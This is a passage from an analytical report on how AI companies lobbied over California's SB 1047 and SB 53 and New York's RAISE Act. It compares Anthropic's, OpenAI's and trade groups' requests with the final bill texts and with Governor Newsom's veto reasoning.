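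| Publish a redacted safety framework and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the division | File with the division; no duty to publish | Publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and keep the full text for the model's public life plus five years | Granted |
| Remove all whistleblower duties that mention contractors | Contractors may not silence staff, and must post notices and run a complaints process | Contractors still may not silence staff; the developer handles notices and complaints | Partly granted |
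| Cover a fine-tuned model only if fine-tuning costs at least $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations; no dollar figure | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | Courts may order deletion after harm or for an imminent risk | No mention of either | Partly granted |
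| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

The final bill granted five of the fifteen requests, partly granted six and refused four. The six main requests split evenly, two in each group. A few of these labels are debatable. The military request could count as partly granted, because the new exemption for federal contracts relates to the concern behind it. The publication request could be rated lower, because developers still had to file yearly compliance statements with the Attorney General.

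Under the amended bill, the state could still act before any harm occurred. It could seek the large fines over an imminent threat to public safety, and it could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, over any violation. The July text had allowed injunctions only after harm or for an imminent risk. Press reports overstated the change to pre-harm enforcement. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* said the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

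In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill, described the new injunction clause as a simplification. He pointed out that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so injunctions would still be hard to obtain.

The final bill was more lenient on fines than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a developer that had no safety framework, or lied about it, before any harm occurred. Under the final text, a court could order such a developer to write one, but the state could not collect the bill's large fine unless the failure caused harm or an imminent risk.

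The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning mattered more for later years than for 2024. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, and a $10 million threshold exempts almost nobody. It could exempt more developers later, because computing gets cheaper and the state could lower the operation count from 2027, but no agency could change the dollar figure, as Calvin noted. Anthropic's version would have exempted more firms, with a threshold of $100 million for fine-tuning a model that originally cost $1 billion.

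This request would have spared smaller firms, as would the request for an agency that could raise the coverage threshold but not lower it. Neither request therefore fits the theory that large developers use safety rules to raise their rivals' costs.

The same amendment appears to contain a drafting error. The bill made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of their models. The final text also included the $10 million figure in that definition. Read literally, the definition excludes a copy that somebody fine-tunes for less than $10 million, even if the fine-tuning removes the safeguards. Anthropic did not ask for that in its letter.

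### Anthropic's verdict

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Newsom a letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, assessing the amended bill. The company called the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which roughly matches the table. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. This stopped short of the support Anthropic had promised if all its requested changes were made.

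Amodei saw three main benefits. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and tell the truth about them, liability would depend partly on how good the frameworks were, and companies would have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. He also thought companies like his could manage the burden of compliance.

The company's first remaining concern was auditing. The Government Operations Agency could now issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of "reasonable care". Anthropic feared that prescriptive rules might return this way. It also objected that the Attorney General "retains" broad authority to seek injunctions before any harm, although on paper the amendments had widened that authority. The letter listed the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules as unresolved. (The 15-day deadline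 came back a year later, in SB 53.)

Anthropic also used the letter to urge the government, if Newsom signed the bill, to "avoid overreach" in applying the points the company had failed to change.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two amended versions from August, dated the 19th and the 22nd. The second appeared the day after Anthropic's letter, so the company was judging a text that was not quite final. Comparing the July version with the enrolled bill captures both rounds of amendments, and some of the differences may be unrelated to the deal that Wiener announced on 15 August.

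### Who else wanted the changes

The best evidence that the letter mattered is Wiener's statement, carried by Pluribus News, that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments" Anthropic proposed, though not all of them.

But Wiener had his own reasons to say so. He called Anthropic a world leader on both innovation and safety, and amendments from such a company look like improvements rather than concessions to an industry lobby. He also said he had addressed the concerns of "many others in the industry". A TechCrunch report, reproduced in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, credited the amendments to Anthropic "and other opponents".

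Calvin credited other groups with several of the changes. He said the pricing rule was dropped because of feedback from startups and larger companies, and the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders worried about institutional overhead. He presented the $10 million threshold as protection for open-source developers, who build on models that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic asked for all three changes, but it was probably one of several groups that did, and the first two might well have happened without its letter.

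Legislators had also begun changing some of these provisions before Anthropic wrote. The amendments of 3 July dropped a plan for the division to accredit auditors and left it only to issue guidance on how to audit. The clause on reasonable care also has an earlier source. The July bill directed the division to draft jury instructions on whether a developer's safety framework was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers, and the final bill uses the same three adjectives in its list of factors. Anthropic's request seems to have moved an existing idea from advisory instructions into the law.

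Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in the bill's details. Anthropic complained in its letter that developers cannot specify every test before a training run that lasts months, and the final bill required the detailed test records before release instead of before training. Calvin gave nearly the same reason for that change and credited no other group with it. Anthropic also suggested publishing a redacted safety framework and keeping a copy for five years, and "plus five years" appears in the final text. Someone else could have made the same suggestions in private, but coincidence is less likely for details like these than for a popular demand such as abolishing a new agency.

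Senator Scott Wiener may also have needed the amendments to win enough votes. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows that the bill passed easily before August, by 32–1 in the Senate and by 8–0 and 9–1 in two Assembly committees. But Fortune (2024) reported that on 28 August it passed the full Assembly by 41–9, with the minimum number of votes required. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, gave the result as 49–15, presumably because more members voted once the outcome was clear. The Los Angeles Times (2024) had reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

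Wiener was also short of time, because the Assembly had to pass the bill by 31 August (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). With two weeks left and a need for concessions, he would probably have found a ready-made list useful, especially one from a developer that had offered its support in return. Anthropic's letter may therefore have affected which concessions he made more than whether he made any. That would fit Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free staff work for allies.

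An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the amended bill on 23 August, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), and Newsom vetoed it in September.

The state budget is a weaker explanation. Abolishing the Frontier Model Division might have saved little, because the July text let it charge developers fees to cover its costs. *Suspense File* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' list of its 15 August decisions, gives results such as "Do pass as amended" without reasons. Cost could explain why the division was removed, but not the new rules on testing or fine-tuning.

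### Did the changes weaken the bill?

The limit on fines was the change that most clearly weakened the bill. A developer that skipped its safety tests would have paid nothing if no harm resulted. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, said the change loosened legal liability, though it considered the bill's basic framework intact. Fines that depend on harm are especially inadequate for catastrophes. They come too late for the victims, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay, so the threat of liability may deter less than it should.

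Calvin defended the limit as a response to concerns about premature enforcement and noted that it still allowed fines for an imminent risk. Anthropic's argument that the science was not mature enough for fixed standards also has some merit, because fining developers for failing the wrong test would encourage wasted effort. But that argument does not apply to a developer with no safety framework at all, and Anthropic had not asked the state to give up its power to act early in such a case.

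The move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to judge. Anthropic criticised the old phrase in its letter and used the new one, but did not list the replacement as a separate request. The test in the July text was how much confidence a safety framework gave that the developer's models would not be unreasonably dangerous. In the final text, it became whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable person would have been. Courts have long experience with this second test, as Calvin argued, and it does not punish a company for dangers that nobody could have foreseen. It also lets a developer defend itself by comparison with its competitors, which weakens the standard if the whole industry is careless. The bill guarded against this by making the comparison "relevant but not conclusive".

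A smaller edit loosened the central ban on dangerous releases. Under the July text, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final bill changed this wording to "will cause or materially enable". Anthropic did not request either change in its letter. Calvin said the word "materially" was meant to protect a developer whose model gave a malicious user no real help.

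When the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, California lost an office that would have reviewed developers' certificates, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on violations. The Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds and the safety guidance, but it had many other responsibilities. The board that approved its rules grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The final bill also barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, a protection against capture that the July bill lacked.

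The amended bill had stronger disclosure requirements. The July version required developers to show their safety frameworks only to the state, but the final version required them to publish redacted copies, as Anthropic had asked. They also had to publish redacted audit reports, which Anthropic had not requested. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, under binding rules, and auditors could be fined for misconduct. However, the agency had until January 2027 to write those rules, so the first audits could have taken place without them.

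## The companies that opposed SB 1047, and the governor's veto

While Anthropic bargained over SB 1047, most of the industry tried to stop it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. Investors, trade associations and several of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and gave his reasons in writing. The opponents had made their arguments in dated letters, so readers can check which of those arguments he used.

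### What Google, Meta and OpenAI argued

Google and Meta objected in writing in June, two months before the August amendments. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported that Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, told Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. In Meta's five-page letter to Wiener, Rob Sherman objected more specifically to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to duties he considered unrealistic for open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a direct stake in open source because it let anyone download its Llama models and could not control what people then did with them.

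OpenAI (2024) waited until 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, to send Wiener a letter opposing the bill, with a copy to Newsom. Anthropic cautiously approved the amended bill the same day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's focus on safety but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. He argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should have a narrower role, such as making laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

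Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety frameworks, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state enforcing such rules, not to what they required. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter, but he doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He also cited two former defence officials who had endorsed the bill, and said that leaving California would not help a company, since the bill covered anyone who did business there.

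Kwon's examples support Wiener's doubts about Congress. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. As he described them, one would back the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which develops tests and guidance; another would widen access to research computing; and the third would support AI education. None of them would have required developers to test their models. A company gives up little by supporting federal regulation in principle when no binding federal bill is close to passing.

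Wiener's answer about relocation was less complete. Opponents had also warned that companies might withhold their models from Californians, as Meta had recently done with some advanced models in Europe, and a law that covers everyone doing business in the state does not prevent that.

Microsoft took no position on the bill, though it too preferred federal legislation, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

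### Investors and trade associations

The most detailed criticism came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter of 2 August, the firm called the bill's thresholds arbitrary and predicted that they would soon apply to startups, because the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. It objected that company officers would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury. It also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce too heavily.

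The firm argued that startups often spend more than $100 million on training, and it pointed out that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold was the cost of training a single model, which can be far less than a company's total funding. The firm was right, however, that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning a covered model.

Trade associations had opposed the bill from the start. On 26 March, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI made the same argument five months later.

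On 6 September, after the bill passed, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom to veto it. They called the thresholds "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", and argued that cheaper models could still cause critical harm. They wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of its development. They compared the bill to a law that made an engine's designer automatically liable for any dangerous car built with it. The comparison exaggerated the final bill, which required only reasonable care.

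Other business groups made narrower cases:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and feared that small businesses would lose access to open-source models.
- Two technology associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), wanted to leave standards to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, because the science of measuring AI risks was still "in their infancy", as they put it.
- NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups wanted the state to punish people who misuse AI, and called the harms that the bill addressed "entirely theoretical".

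Newsom received fewer independent opinions than the number of these letters suggests. The National Venture Capital Association signed CalChamber's request and six days later sent its own (NVCA, 2024), which repeats one of CalChamber's sentences word for word. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both CalChamber's letter and NetChoice's. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, he would have learned little from such repetition.

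Some critics had little in common with the big developers. Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser, wrote that responsibility for safety should be "tailored and proportionate". Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who also manages an AI investment fund, told KQED that lawmakers should regulate concrete applications rather than hypothetical risks of the technology.

### Members of Congress

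Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, acknowledging that members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not yet exist, and that it neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also expected developers to stop releasing open-source models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse.

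Lofgren also objected that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. However, the shutdown duty would have applied only to models developers directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would not have covered copies others had downloaded.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as calling it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi criticised the bill separately, and Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* lists a Republican, Jay Obernolte, among those who called for its rejection. Wiener was expected to run for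 Pelosi's seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter, but Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the new publication requirements but still asked the Assembly's Speaker to stop the bill. They feared that it would entrench the largest AI companies by discouraging the open models that small firms use, and that those companies would then influence their regulator. But Google, Meta and OpenAI were all trying to defeat the bill, probably because they expected it to cost them more than they would gain from any harm to smaller rivals. Their opposition is evidence against the theory that large developers wanted SB 1047 to raise their rivals' costs.

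### The bill's supporters

Besides the advocacy groups that sponsored it, the bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. On 3 September, Public Citizen and other civil-society groups urged Newsom to sign it in a letter described in the Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024). They called the bill "remarkably light-touch", repeating a phrase from an earlier open letter by four other supporters.

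Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August, calling it "a tough call" in a post that KQED quoted. His company xAI trains frontier models and would probably have had to comply, so his support seems to go against his business interest more than OpenAI's opposition does. But xAI was also a newcomer, and a newcomer may benefit if regulation slows the leaders.

Some of the labs' employees disagreed with their employers. In September, current and former staff of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. Employees may also have influenced its text. According to LAist, an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in June, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI wrote a separate letter. The expanded rules would have let people such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, tell the Attorney General about any model capable of causing critical harm.

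### The veto

After the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, the Senate approved the final version 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate's majority was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was five votes short of the 54 required.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any such law to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

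The table sets the opponents' main arguments beside Newsom's.

| Argument against the bill | Who had made it | Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold based on size misses smaller dangerous models | CalChamber | His main reason |
| The state should regulate uses of AI instead of development | CalChamber, NetChoice | Partly adopted: he wanted rules to take account of how a system is used |
| The evidence and standards are not ready | Meta, Lofgren, SIIA and CTA | Partly adopted: he asked for rules based on evidence |
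| The bill would harm innovation | Nearly all opponents | Adopted, but in one clause |
| Regulation should be federal | OpenAI, CalChamber, Lofgren and Eshoo | Rejected: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| The dangers are theoretical | NetChoice | Rejected: he would not wait for a catastrophe |
| Open-source development would suffer | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Not mentioned |
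| Companies or investment would leave California | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber | Not mentioned |

CalChamber's letter is the closest match to Newsom's veto message, since it made his main argument three weeks earlier. Taken literally, that argument implies that the law should cover more models, but CalChamber did not ask for that. Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the bill's threshold, arguing that it would soon cover too many.

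Newsom did not formally accept OpenAI's central argument, but his decisions came close to the division of labour that the company had suggested. He vetoed the bill on frontier models but, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, signed 17 other AI-related bills on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency.

The closest match to Newsom's wording comes from a member of Congress. In her August letter, Lofgren supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Somebody in his office had probably read her letter, although the phrase is ordinary enough that the match could be a coincidence.

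It is hard to tell how much the companies influenced Lofgren's arguments. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff regularly consulted industry and investors, but also academics, civil society and federal agencies. Some of Lofgren's points had appeared in Meta's June letter. OpenAI, NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited her or her colleagues to support their own positions. An argument that began with a company could therefore have reached Newsom with a legislator's authority behind it, but the letters do not show who persuaded whom.

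### Did the companies cause the veto?

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. She said that the bill's failure demonstrated the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Her evidence was the failure itself, which could have had other causes.

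Wiener complained in the same press release that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. The size threshold had been in the bill since its first hearings, so Newsom's office had months to object to it. The delay may mean that Newsom chose his reasons after making his decision, or that he preferred not to negotiate over a bill before it reached him.

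Another critic, TheZvi, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. If so, the "stringent standards" Newsom objected to were milder than he implied.

Some evidence suggests that Newsom needed little persuading. At a symposium in Berkeley earlier in 2024, he had warned that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position", and CalChamber quoted this in its veto request. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, CalChamber was supplying arguments to an ally. However, its coalition had been lobbying since March, so the industry may have contributed even to Newsom's earlier doubts.

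A governor may also protect a major industry without being asked. Newsom opened his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Even without OpenAI's letter, he would have known that they mattered to the state's economy. Opposition from Pelosi and other prominent Democrats would also have made a veto easier to defend within his party.

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li to help lead an expert group on new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had opposed the bill and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. Her appointment shows that an opponent of the bill had access to the governor, but not that she or anyone else changed his mind.

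The letters show that Newsom had access to the opponents' arguments and used several of them, but they don't prove that he would otherwise have signed the bill. Records of his private meetings or early drafts of the veto message would be better evidence, especially if they showed that he was leaning towards signing before a company intervened.

### Bargaining compared with outright opposition

Anthropic's conditional support appears to have changed the text of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill, so neither the amendments that weakened it nor those that strengthened it became law. Google, Meta and OpenAI had wanted the bill to fail.

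Opponents also got some of what they wanted from the August amendments. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz complained about the perjury clause, the lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the discretion given to the Frontier Model Division. On 15 August, Wiener announced amendments that addressed all three. CalChamber acknowledged the change to the perjury clause, but dismissed the amendments as touching only "the edges of the bill" and still asked for a veto. An opponent can accept concessions and give nothing in return, but a company that offers conditional support has to give some support if it wants its next offer to be credible.

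Anthropic's bargaining power probably depended on these opponents. Wiener told KQED that he had amended the bill largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. If the bill had been sure to become law, he would have had less reason to make concessions to win one developer's support. But the amendments did not address Newsom's main objection. They left the size threshold in place, and Anthropic had not asked Wiener to replace it with a measure of risk.

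Outright opposition also has a limit, because a veto stops only one bill. Newsom wrote in the same message that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he committed to working with the legislature on a new approach. The companies that had opposed SB 1047 would therefore have to decide the following year whether to fight again or negotiate over the wording.

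## State safety laws of 2025 and 2026 compared with what companies asked for

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt at a safety law, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. By then, AI companies had made many of their requests in writing, so readers can check which requests ended up in the statutes.

The biggest developers were already doing most of what SB 53's central duty requires. A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it pointed to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The law also requires a report on each new model, but a developer can include it in the system card, a technical document that some labs already publish when they launch a model. SB 53's sponsors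 and their allies used this overlap to promote the bill, calling the duties "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter reproduced in the Senate's floor analysis.

The law adds the threat of a fine for ignoring the framework. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker than the old one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said the bill was based on developers "defining their own safety protocols", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

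### Requests that SB 1047 had refused

The final version of SB 1047 left out four of the fifteen changes Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter. SB 53 includes three of those four and part of the other. The table lists these four requests first, then three of Anthropic's broader proposals. Details of SB 53 come from the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

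| Anthropic's request in 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Granted |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies must identify large customers | No such duty | Granted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all for other grave harms | No exclusion; catch-all included | Excludes lawful federal activity; closed list of dangerous conduct | Granted |
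| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the safety framework | Protects reports of any breach of safety duties, or of an unreasonable risk | Protects safety staff who report a breach of the disclosure rules, or a specific and substantial danger | Partly granted |
| Leave the content of the framework to the developer | Duty of reasonable care, with state guidance | List of topics to cover, but no standards | Granted |
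| Before any harm, penalise only missing or ignored frameworks, lies about them, and imminent catastrophes | Large fines only after harm or for an imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Fines of up to $1 million for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and ignored frameworks | Largely granted |
| After a catastrophe, hold a developer liable if its poor framework contributed | Quality of the framework counts in judging reasonable care | No new liability | Not granted |

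The law's new whistleblower protection is broader than Anthropic wanted in that employees may report a serious danger even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, a narrower group than Anthropic wanted.

On liability, SB 53 is more lenient than Anthropic's proposal, which would have given developers a reason to write a good framework. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that when Wiener announced his July 2025 amendments on social media, he ended one message with "No liability". A developer therefore faces little risk under the law if it writes a thin framework and follows it.

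The six full or partial matches shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence that Anthropic shaped SB 53. After the veto, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and almost any lighter bill would have satisfied several of Anthropic's requests at once. SB 53 does closely match the company's 2024 letter on one small detail, which is that a developer that redacts its published documents must keep the full text for five years, the period Anthropic had suggested. But Wiener had already put a similar rule into SB 1047, so he may have copied it from there.

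### Changes in the bill's last two months

Before the bill was weakened, Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made it stricter. On 16 July 2025, the committee added annual outside audits over the objections of technology companies. It delayed the audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to its July analysis.

The Appropriations Committee weakened the bill on 29 August, and another round of amendments on 5 September made dozens of changes, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The audits disappeared and the maximum fine fell. Several less noticed differences between the July and September texts also helped developers:

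- The theft of a model became reportable only if somebody dies or is injured as a result.
- A loss of control over a model became reportable only if it kills or injures someone, whereas the July text had also counted damage to property.
- Developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

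Two changes, however, made the rules stricter. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and large developers must now review their frameworks every year.

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the final amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and "stakeholders". So companies took part in the negotiations, but none of these accounts links a particular company to a particular edit.

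### What the companies and trade groups said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, so it could not have used its support to bargain for changes unless it had offered that support privately beforehand. It also said California should go further. It warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. The last request conflicts with the amendment that removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered, so Anthropic probably did not ask for that amendment. The request also differs from Anthropic's position in 2024, when it wanted a state agency to be able to raise the coverage threshold but not lower it. However, a company risks little by asking for stricter rules once the text is settled.

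OpenAI made its main request directly to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked him to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the Code of Practice for companies covered by the European Union's AI Act, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would probably have qualified at once, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code and had also committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models.

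Lehane argued that the federal government, unlike a state, can run tests that require secret information and national security expertise. That is a reasonable argument for relying on federal testing, but the proposal would have let a company satisfy the law by signing an agreement, even if the agreement was less demanding than California's rules. Under SB 53's narrower version, the Office of Emergency Services can accept only federal rules, not European ones, and only if they are at least as strict as the state's.

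OpenAI never endorsed SB 53, according to Fortune (2025). A reposted news account, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed the bill, after Wiener had appealed directly to the major AI companies. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against it.

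The trade associations were more openly hostile, although the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for improving the bill. In comments on the 5 September text, they asked for 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, more time to report incidents that take long to investigate, and no special whistleblower law for one industry. They also asked for a provision that developers are not responsible for models that someone else has substantially modified. The Assembly passed the same text a week later by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan, so the associations won none of these final requests.

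Some objections from the companies' allies were out of date. In opposing SB 53, the Chamber of Progress attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which had been part of SB 1047. The $100 million figure added to SB 53 in July referred to a company's annual revenue.

### The governor's expert group

The main rival explanation for SB 53's contents is that they were shaped by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Anthropic described the group as "academics and industry experts". Li had the most obvious conflict of interest, since she had founded an AI startup and opposed SB 1047.

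The group's June 2025 report called for developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It compared developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. The report suggested requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also favoured protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal conduct, and recommended outside evaluation.

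All but the last of these recommendations are in SB 53, and in their letter the bill's sponsors traced its main parts to them one by one. Both the experts and several companies favoured published safety frameworks, so it is impossible to tell from the final text whose advice mattered more. The experts' advice also gave Wiener an argument that no company could supply, because Newsom himself had commissioned their report.

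Cases where the law departed from the experts' advice are more informative. The bill's audits put one of the experts' recommendations into practice, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee's September analysis. That is good evidence that those opponents changed the bill.

The second departure was from the advice of the experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer instead of the model. The law raised the revenue threshold. The trade associations had made the same objection as the experts, so they probably did not prompt the change. OpenAI is a more plausible source, since Lehane had asked Newsom in August to exempt smaller developers from costly state rules. Anthropic also praised the exemption for smaller companies. Startups and their investors stood to benefit too, so OpenAI's request may have made no difference.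 Whoever prompted it, the change does not fit the theory that large developers use safety laws to raise their rivals' costs.

Companies probably had not captured this expert group. It recommended audits, which the industry's associations resisted, and if companies had captured it, they would hardly have needed to remove one of its main recommendations from the bill. An expert group can still carry industry views into a law, especially if a governor chooses its members.

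### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. MultiState explained that the bill would have barred developers from releasing any model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to report incidents that merely increased the risk of harm.

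In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's whole text with SB 53's, Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The proposal removed the ban on dangerous releases and required reports only after harm had occurred. It capped fines at $1 million instead of $30 million for repeat offenders. The RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, while Hochul's version placed its main duties on those with revenue above $500 million. A startup that spent heavily on a powerful model but had few customers would have escaped those duties.

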